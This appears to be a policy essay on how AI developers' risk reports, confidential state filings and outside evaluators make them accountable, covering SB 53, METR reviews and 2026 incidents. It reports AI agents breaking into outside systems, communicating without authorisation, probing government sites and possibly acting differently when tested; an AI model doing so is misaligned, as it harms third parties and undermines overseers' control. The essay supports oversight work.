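An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended.

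The case for confidentiality is reasonable. It protects trade secrets and details of safeguards, and it may let a company write more frankly to an official than it would to the press. The law allows the Office of Emergency Services to show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know, and journalists cannot obtain them under the California Public Records Act.

The state does not get the full benefit of this protection, however, because developers send it only a summary. If so few people can read the document, developers have less reason to leave out detail. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives full Model Reports.

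The public lost the chance to compare a company's account of its internal models with what it says elsewhere. Suppose a developer tells the state in April that staff review all the code its AI agents write, and an incident in June shows that they review only half. If the developer had published its assessment, a journalist or former employee could point out the discrepancy. Because the summary is confidential, an official has to notice the discrepancy and persuade the attorney general to act.

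Employees can partly make up for this. SB 53 protects those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that a developer has broken the law's disclosure rules. But legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections when they narrowed the bill, so fewer people can safely report a misleading summary.

As a middle option, the legislature could have applied the rules for released models to internal models, perhaps with a delay of a few months, and required developers to send the complete assessments to the state. Under those rules, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions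 as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

### What Anthropic may redact

Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum. It may redact a report to comply with laws or contracts, protect intellectual property or personal privacy, or withhold information that someone could use to cause harm, among other reasons. It will disclose each redaction in the public version and try to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general.

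Readers can therefore see where information is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds. An outside reviewer can tell them. Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside review of its reports, but its policy makes a review compulsory in only two situations. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, in which case the review may be public or private. The second is when a report meets both of these conditions:

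- It covers a model that Anthropic has judged "highly capable" (past its automated-research threshold).
- It is "significantly redacted". This means that the redactions omit information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each judge a report to be significantly redacted, which is safer than leaving the decision to one person. Employees who have read the full text can also raise concerns. But GovAI notes that "highly capable" is a very high bar. As of the August report, Anthropic had not declared that any model met it, so it could have redacted that report heavily without having to commission a review, unless the Trust had asked for one.

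The redaction test also applies only to material Anthropic removes from a report, not to material it never included. A short report with little evidence and no redactions would pass, even if readers could not properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic's other content rules would still apply, but no outsider would have to check whether the company had followed them before readers relied on the report.

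Once a compulsory review begins, the reviewer has fairly good access. Anthropic must send the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. It may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and fear of a leak is not a sufficient reason. Anthropic can split the chapters among specialists, provided at least one reviewer sees each chapter. Reviewers assess the evidence, reasoning and redactions, and may criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review as long as they do not publish confidential information.

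The timing is less satisfactory, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will already have approved the report, and a review that uses all the time allowed will end 37 days after the board receives it. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

Anthropic's conflict rules forbid the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not be related to, in a romantic relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic.

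The rules are looser about income. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A consultancy that earned a tenth of its revenue from Anthropic would not fit that description, but it could still have a lot to lose from a harsh review.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The reviews so far have been voluntary, and METR has done most of them. Its publications list, *Featured Research*, includes three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026.

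METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of how such a review works. Anthropic sent METR redacted and unredacted drafts on 20 August, and METR published its review 69 days later. Anthropic also provided an internal team's critique, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence it had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR then asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.

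One of these questions led Anthropic to correct parts of its report. The company first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which monitors rely on. METR asked for details, which a reader of the published text would have had no reason to do. Anthropic then investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, which is only slightly reassuring after one interview. If one in five relevant employees knew of a problem, interviewing one at random would have a 20 percent chance of reaching someone who knew, while interviewing five would have a 67 percent chance. METR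 also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into newer models.

Anthropic's redactions were fairly small and mostly covered how it trains models and how one generation differs from the next. METR found them justified and accurately marked. It thought only the details about differences between models mattered to its assessment, and recommended that Anthropic summarise them. Anthropic then disclosed in the public report that METR had seen its compute estimate, without publishing the figure, so readers at least knew that an outside reviewer had examined it.

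METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low. An earlier version of its review made 6 significant and 17 minor criticisms. The published version made 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR still thought the model might have misaligned motives that did not appear in its reasoning. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's awareness of being tested had not distorted the alignment results, and that Anthropic had not explained how complex some kinds of sabotage would need to be. METR did not think these points changed the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that will be less useful for later models.

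Anthropic could review METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, and it made no changes. METR considered the review a reasonable precaution, given the confidential material it had seen, and understood that the purpose was to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted copy, and published its review 29 days after the report. Anthropic had meanwhile sent a revised report, so METR reviewed both versions separately. It did the same with the February chapter on automated research. This is good practice because readers can still see the company's original claims and the faults the reviewer found, even after the company has corrected them.

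METR was much more critical of that February chapter. Anthropic relied heavily on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

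METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic's rating would miss METR's criticism of the evidence. METR recommended a larger survey with more precise answers, and other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress.

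Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August chapter on misalignment for METR under different terms. They relied on the report alone. Reviewers who see only the report can find weaknesses in its argument, as thezvi did, but they are unlikely to discover that a fact behind it is wrong. Anthropic could also veto the METR reviewers' text, and although it removed nothing, even an unused veto may make reviewers more cautious about what they write.

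### One assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, gave the companies less control over the result. Each company gave METR access to its best internal models and their raw reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

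METR let participants leave without public notice at any time before they approved the use of their information, so readers cannot tell from the report whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. A company with alarming results would have the most reason to leave. METR could announce the participants at the start next time, although some might then refuse to join.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their private information. METR decided for itself what was important to its conclusions, and stated that the companies had removed none of it except where it noted otherwise. It admitted that they had removed some interesting supporting details, and that it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the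 companies.

METR explained that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that this affected both the terms and smaller decisions. One reader commented that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need its evaluations. METR stands by its conclusions, and its frankness about these compromises makes the conclusions easier to judge. But the report is of little use to anyone who wants to know which of the four companies is safest.

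METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, but gives no findings from it. If those months are the assessment window, at least 138 days separate the two exercises. During that time, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR studied the attack separately, but a quarterly industry-wide assessment would have been more likely to catch the conditions that led to it.

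### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

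*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need to see a company's working systems. A model may behave well when tested through an external connection, while the company gives it too many permissions internally or fails to act on warnings about it. Evaluators on site can also follow up unexpected findings more easily, and the company can show them sensitive material without sending it elsewhere.

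The early pilots were small. METR ran a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the two groups could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

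The two nonprofits also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose work computers never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this.

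OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators expect more transparency in future. Withholding the details of a security flaw is sensible, but readers should at least know that something is missing. The public learned less about redactions here than from METR's four-company report, although these evaluators had closer access to the company's systems.

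Anthropic agreed to more open terms in October. On the 15th it announced that six METR employees had begun working in its offices, according to Clubic's French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk evaluators, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. They cannot see customer data or privileged conversations with lawyers. Anthropic also generally withholds details of model architecture, because METR may work with competitors, but says it will try to share them when there is a strong enough reason.

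METR may publish its views on the level of risk, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer colleagues can check the team's conclusions.

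Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed. The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

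Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. An evaluator may therefore have the least freedom when it is new and outsiders can't yet judge its work. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood did not have the right to disclose this in the summer pilot.

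Some information is both commercially valuable and important for judging risk, so a promise to redact only trade secrets will not settle every dispute. For example, competitors would like to know the effective compute behind Opus 4, and METR needed the figure to judge how capable the model was. In such cases, a reviewer can publish its conclusion without the figure, as METR did in 2025.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, with developers having only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. A developer that refuses a request for access should tell the evaluators why. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Continuous assessment would avoid the gaps between METR's industry assessments and let evaluators check whether a company's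 fixes still work months later.

The evaluators also need someone to report to if a company ignores them. Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee responsible for responding to the findings, and send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Trust. The company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. As the practice matures, evaluators would take the most serious unresolved cases to a government body.

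### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks governments or a shared fund should provide the money in the long term.

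More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. According to AFP, the signatories wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. They also opposed any payment that depends on the evaluator's findings, though this condition would allow an ordinary fee.

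The condition about other business is harder for Accenture to meet. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025. Accenture could lose more from a damaged partnership than from a cancelled evaluation. This does not prove that its evaluators will be lenient, but readers will have reason to discount a favourable report even if the evaluators did the work well.

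METR, by contrast, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although companies give it free access to models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. METR's own account of the four-company assessment suggests a more specific problem, which is that even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for future access.

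The terms also vary between METR's projects. According to Tom's Guide, METR was not paid for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The evaluation covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, and METR stated that it had not assessed alignment. A company that cites such an evaluation as evidence of independent testing should state these terms and limits beside the result.

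Evaluators also rely on staff who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. A company could reduce that fear by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators, and by letting evaluators contact them without a manager's approval.

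Even a well-paid, fully independent evaluator would have limited methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results generalize much beyond the settings in which a model was tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Access to a company's real systems should help with the first problem, but evaluators would then also have to deal with the second.

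Most of these arrangements are voluntary, though Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028. A company can choose its evaluator, limit the work and decline to renew the agreement. A shared fund that chose evaluators and paid them over several years would remove some of the pressure on them, since no single company could end an evaluator's income after a bad report. Companies could still refuse access unless a law or binding agreement required it.

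## Whether reporting has made AI developers more accountable

Readers can check a company's accountability by looking at what happened after something went wrong: whether outsiders learned of the problem, whether they could judge how serious it was, and whether the company then changed course or faced consequences. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, Anthropic told the public in August about its missing classifiers, but readers still depend on the company's own account of whether anyone took advantage of the gap.

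The evidence consists mainly of studies that grade company policies, two periodic reports from one developer, several serious incidents in 2026, and a California law in force for less than a year.

### How much companies have promised

A company is easier to hold to account if it has said in advance what it will do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined how specific those promises are. They did the work at SaferAI, which also rates AI companies' risk management. They graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

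Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting practices that other companies already use.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
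|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Some of the weakest scores are on points important to accountability. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without making them measurable. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. A company with such a framework could publish an alarming risk report without having broken any promise. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so they may have nobody on staff responsible for noticing broken promises.

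Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. They conclude that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold those companies accountable.

The study has important limits. The researchers graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring required judgment. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its practices. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six domains, but Stelling and colleagues examine the frameworks in more detail.

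The study's scores came out before Anthropic issued its first periodic report, so they are a baseline rather than a test of periodic reporting. Someone could repeat the study in 2027 with the same criteria. Higher scores would be evidence of clearer promises, though not necessarily of safer conduct.

### Anthropic's record on its own schedule

Anthropic published its first two reports 171 days apart, so it kept its promise of one every three to six months. But that is only one interval, and it was close to the six-month limit. Under a strict quarterly rule, the August report would have been 82 days late. The next deadline is in February 2027.

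Accuracy matters more than punctuality, and Anthropic has made some useful corrections to its reports. It revised its April alignment analysis of Claude Mythos Preview three days after publication. According to the document's changelog, one revision clarified that testers had attacked a key component of the company's monitoring system, not the full system. A reader of the original could have thought the tests were more thorough than they were. Because the company dated and described the change, readers could tell what it had got wrong.

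### What the August report let outsiders judge

Anthropic's disclosure about the classifiers was unusually detailed. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 contractors had used the affected platforms, producing roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The fault also stopped the system from recording the exchanges it would normally have flagged.

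Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 conversations from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It also concluded that similar problems it did not know about were more likely to exist.

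Outsiders can follow this argument but can't check it, because the conclusion depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed, and they can't search the transcripts themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the report by the time Anthropic published it.

Another part of the report is even harder to assess. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The model's review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the models' alignment, when the company could have described it in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but readers still don't know what the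 incident was.

Thresholds also make it harder to hold developers accountable, because a company can revise one as its models approach it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have reached a different conclusion. thezvi thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He expects Anthropic to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. If he's right, readers learn more from the company's general judgment than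 from whether a model has officially crossed a threshold, which makes it harder to establish that the company has broken a rule.

Most people will only encounter a report this long through summaries, which vary in quality. The Next Web reported that most of the early coverage led with the misalignment rating, though it considered the classifier failure more serious. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described the report's first threat model as covering catastrophic harms such as help with biological weapons, but that threat model is about misaligned AI, and Anthropic treats weapons separately.

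### The incidents of 2026

Several failures that would belong in any good risk report became known in 2026. Their dates give a rough idea of what a stricter reporting schedule could have achieved.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing classifiers at Anthropic | May 2025 to April 2026 | Apparently April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
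| Misuse of Anthropic models by contractors | Several weeks in spring 2026 | April 2026, after an outside tip | 14 August 2026 |
| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | From April 2026 | After a review began on 23 July | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026; warning signs in late May | 20 July 2026 | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

For the two failures involving contractors, a quarterly report would probably have informed the public sooner. A report due on 24 May, with a 30-day lag, would have had to cover events up to 24 April. If Anthropic had found by then that the classifiers were missing, it would have had to disclose this 82 days earlier than it did. The same applies to the contractors who had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic stopped that access within 90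 minutes of learning of it but did not tell the public for about four months.

Earlier publication would not have ended either failure sooner, however, because Anthropic had already dealt with both by the time a May report came out. It would mainly have helped other developers that might have had the same weakness.

Anthropic's three breaches are different because nobody at the company seems to have known about them, so it could not have disclosed the April breach in a May report. But once Anthropic started reviewing its records in July, it found and disclosed all three within a week. If preparing a May report had included the same search, the company might have discovered the April breach two months earlier and prevented at least one other, in June. The benefit would have come from the search, which a developer could do every month without publishing a report.

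OpenAI had a better chance to notice its problem earlier. The Office of Rep. Casar notes that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw in late May that models were communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated the matter. About six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

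A public report could have served as a warning only if its coverage date fell after the first signs and it was published before the attack. With 45 days between the first signs and the attack, and a 30-day publication lag, the coverage date would have had to fall within a 15-day period. If the schedule was unrelated to the incident, the chance of this is about 16 percent (15/91) for a quarterly report and about 8 percent for a six-monthly one. Removing the lag would raise the quarterly figure to 49 percent. Even then, someone would have had to recognise that the signs were important enough to include.

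Drafting a report might also have brought the observation from May to senior staff before the report was ready, if the authors had asked every team to list unauthorised behaviour by models. They would have had to ask specifically, because a team that does not consider an event significant is unlikely to volunteer it.

OpenAI's agents probed US government websites over the summer, and the company disclosed this in late September, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI might have disclosed the activity sooner if it had been required to publish quarterly reports and already knew about the activity when preparing one.

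Outsiders also had trouble judging the incidents after they became public. For example, thezvi gives 141,006 as the number of cases of unintended internet access, but this is probably the number of test runs that Anthropic reviewed. The Office of Rep. Casar reads the figure that way in its reply to a letter from the company, but still had to ask which dates, models and kinds of test were included. Three breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but that rate means little if most of the runs carried no risk of a breach.

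Casar also asked how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment. In September he complained that Anthropic had not answered this question, had not fully answered most of his others, and had not released the logs he had requested. A developer could include the number of such incidents in every risk report, using a fixed definition and giving the total number of runs. Readers could then follow the trend and would notice if the company stopped publishing the figure.

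### SB 53's first year

Large developers in California were already required to submit quarterly summaries during these incidents. A company on SB 53's default schedule would have had to submit about three by the end of September. The summaries might have included the warning signs at OpenAI, but the public has no way to find out. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, a version of the bill with a summary of its effects, also lists critical safety incident reports and employees' reports as exempt from public records requests.

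Confidentiality also makes compliance hard to measure. Outsiders can't count the summaries, see which arrived late or learn whether officials asked questions about them. The Office of Emergency Services could publish those numbers without revealing anything sensitive.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February that it was too early to judge its effectiveness (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). By November, some basic questions about implementation were still open, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026). These included which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. The report also calls on California to strengthen its system of outside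 evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the two sides of the new regime share some expertise.

Bailey (2026) is more favourable to this approach in *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it doesn't show that companies have become safer or more honest since the law took effect.

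The incidents revealed a more specific gap. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises what developers must report as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
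- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around safety controls.

Nobody appears to have been hurt when AI models broke into other organisations' systems, so the first category probably did not apply. The second requires harm on a very large scale. The unauthorised communication by OpenAI's agents may have fallen under the third, depending on whether they were deceiving the company. The argument for applying the third category to Mythos 5 is weaker, because the model had concluded that it was in a simulation. A developer could therefore plausibly argue that it did not have to report a real break-in by its own model.

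Legislators created part of this gap. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting trivial events, but near misses are often the best chance to learn about a danger before anyone is hurt.

A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but this may also be difficult to enforce because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework only requires the company to act "as appropriate", the attorney general would struggle to prove that it hadn't.

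California is already considering stronger rules. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would expand incident reporting, have the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsom had recently signed two laws that prepare for some of these changes. One creates a framework for independent audits, and the other creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

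These proposals suggest that state officials do not think disclosure alone is enough. They followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to Random Lengths News. The public learned of these incidents largely from company announcements, victims and the press, so they don't show that the quarterly summaries prompted the state to act.

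### When disclosure changed what a company did

In the clearest example, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and two days later its competitor Anthropic started the search that found Anthropic's three breaches. Without that disclosure, the search might have come much later. The Office of Rep. Casar sees nothing in Anthropic's account to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

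Anthropic then paused some of the riskier training tasks for unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. Some of the tasks were still on hold at the end of August. The company also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest AI agents. OpenAI isolated the model at the centre of its incident and delayed its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards. Both companies therefore changed their practices, and doing so at least delayed some of their work.

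This sequence is good evidence that disclosure can improve safety at other companies, but not that disclosure should follow a schedule, because OpenAI disclosed the incident within a day of working out what had happened. If it had held the news for a report in September, Anthropic would probably have started its search two months later than it did.

Outside reviews have also had some effect. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its 2025 pilot report, and OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found in its current safeguards. In both cases, the reviewers had access to nonpublic information.

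It is harder to find a safeguard that a company changed because of a periodic report. Anthropic had restored its classifiers four months before the August report disclosed the gap. The report did lead Anthropic to correct the risk rating it had published in February, which is valuable but doesn't protect anyone directly. The best evidence of a direct effect is Holden Karnofsky's recollection that colleagues hesitated to weaken safeguards they would later have to explain, but this is an insider's account of a report from 2025.

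Anthropic hoped its disclosures would prompt other developers to look for similar gaps. In August, The Next Web observed that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether competitors looked and found no gaps, found some and did not disclose them, or never looked.

Politicians have paid more attention to the incidents than to the reports. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the same week that OpenAI's incident became public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The timing probably helped the bill get noticed, although its sponsors must have started writing it earlier.

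### Why nobody has isolated the effect

Measuring the effect of periodic reports requires knowing how the same companies would have behaved without them. Comparing Anthropic with developers that do not publish such reports would not reliably show this, because Anthropic already had the highest score in the study by Stelling and colleagues, 16 percentage points above the median, before it started publishing them. If it handled its next incident better than its competitors, that might be because careful companies are more willing to publish reports.

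Comparing Anthropic before and after February 2026 is no easier. In the following months its models became much more capable, the EU gained enforcement powers, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic invited outside evaluators into its offices. Any of these could have changed Anthropic's behaviour.

The different start dates of state laws don't help much in measuring the effect of reporting. The largest developers operate nationally, so California's rules already covered most of the companies that New York's will reach in January. Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold wouldn't work well either, because there are too few frontier developers. Companies well below the threshold may have much weaker models, which would make them poor comparisons.

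Even with a good comparison group, researchers would still have to decide what to count. Suppose a company has ten serious safety failures in a year and discloses two of them. The next year, under a reporting rule, it has six and discloses five. Failures have fallen by 40 percent, but disclosed failures have risen from two to five. A researcher who counted only disclosed failures would conclude that reporting had made the company less safe. The same method would make a company that got better at hiding its failures appear to improve.

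A regulator could produce better evidence by choosing at random which safeguards receive extra scrutiny. Suppose six developers each divided their safeguards into ten groups, and each quarter the regulator randomly picked half of the groups for thorough testing and a written report. After a year there would be 240 observations, one per group per quarter, half of them with the extra scrutiny. An outside auditor could then test all the safeguards in the same way and see whether those recently picked had fewer faults.

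This would measure the combined effect of testing and reporting. To isolate the effect of publication, the regulator could choose, again at random, which reports companies publish immediately and which they publish a year later. It would have to leave out faults that attackers could still exploit. Companies might also take more care with every safeguard if they knew that any safeguard could be picked, which would improve safety but make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

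## What recurring disclosure has done in other industries

Companies in other industries have filed recurring reports for decades, and governments have sometimes changed the rules for only some of them, which gives researchers the comparison group they lack for AI. Each of these older regimes shares a feature with AI risk reports, though none is a close match. Drug companies file scheduled reports that are current as of a fixed date, listed companies have long argued about how often to report, mines and factories disclose harm, and online platforms assess their own risks.

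### Drug safety

Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26 percent chance of including a case. Regulators know they will learn more once many people take the drug, so EU law requires the manufacturer to submit periodic safety update reports.

Each report includes data up to a date called the data lock point, the counterpart of a coverage date. The company then has 70 days to submit the report if it covers a year or less, and 90 days if it covers a longer period. In the report, the company has to weigh the drug's risks against its benefits and estimate how many patients have taken it.

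By default, a company reports every six months until the drug has been on sale for two years, yearly for the next two years, and every three years after that. By the same calculation as for AI reports, a side effect that emerges just after a data lock point could take 253 days to appear in a scheduled report if the drug is new, and more than three years if it is old. Regulators can tolerate this delay because companies must separately report serious suspected side effects within 15 days.

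Longer intervals between safety reports make sense for a drug because it stays the same while evidence about it accumulates. AI developers replace their models every few months, so much of what they learn about one model goes out of date. A developer that kept releasing new models would never reach the stage where a three-year interval was reasonable.

EU regulators also set common data lock points for drugs with the same active substance, so they can assess the reports together. AI developers choose their own dates, which makes their reports harder to compare.

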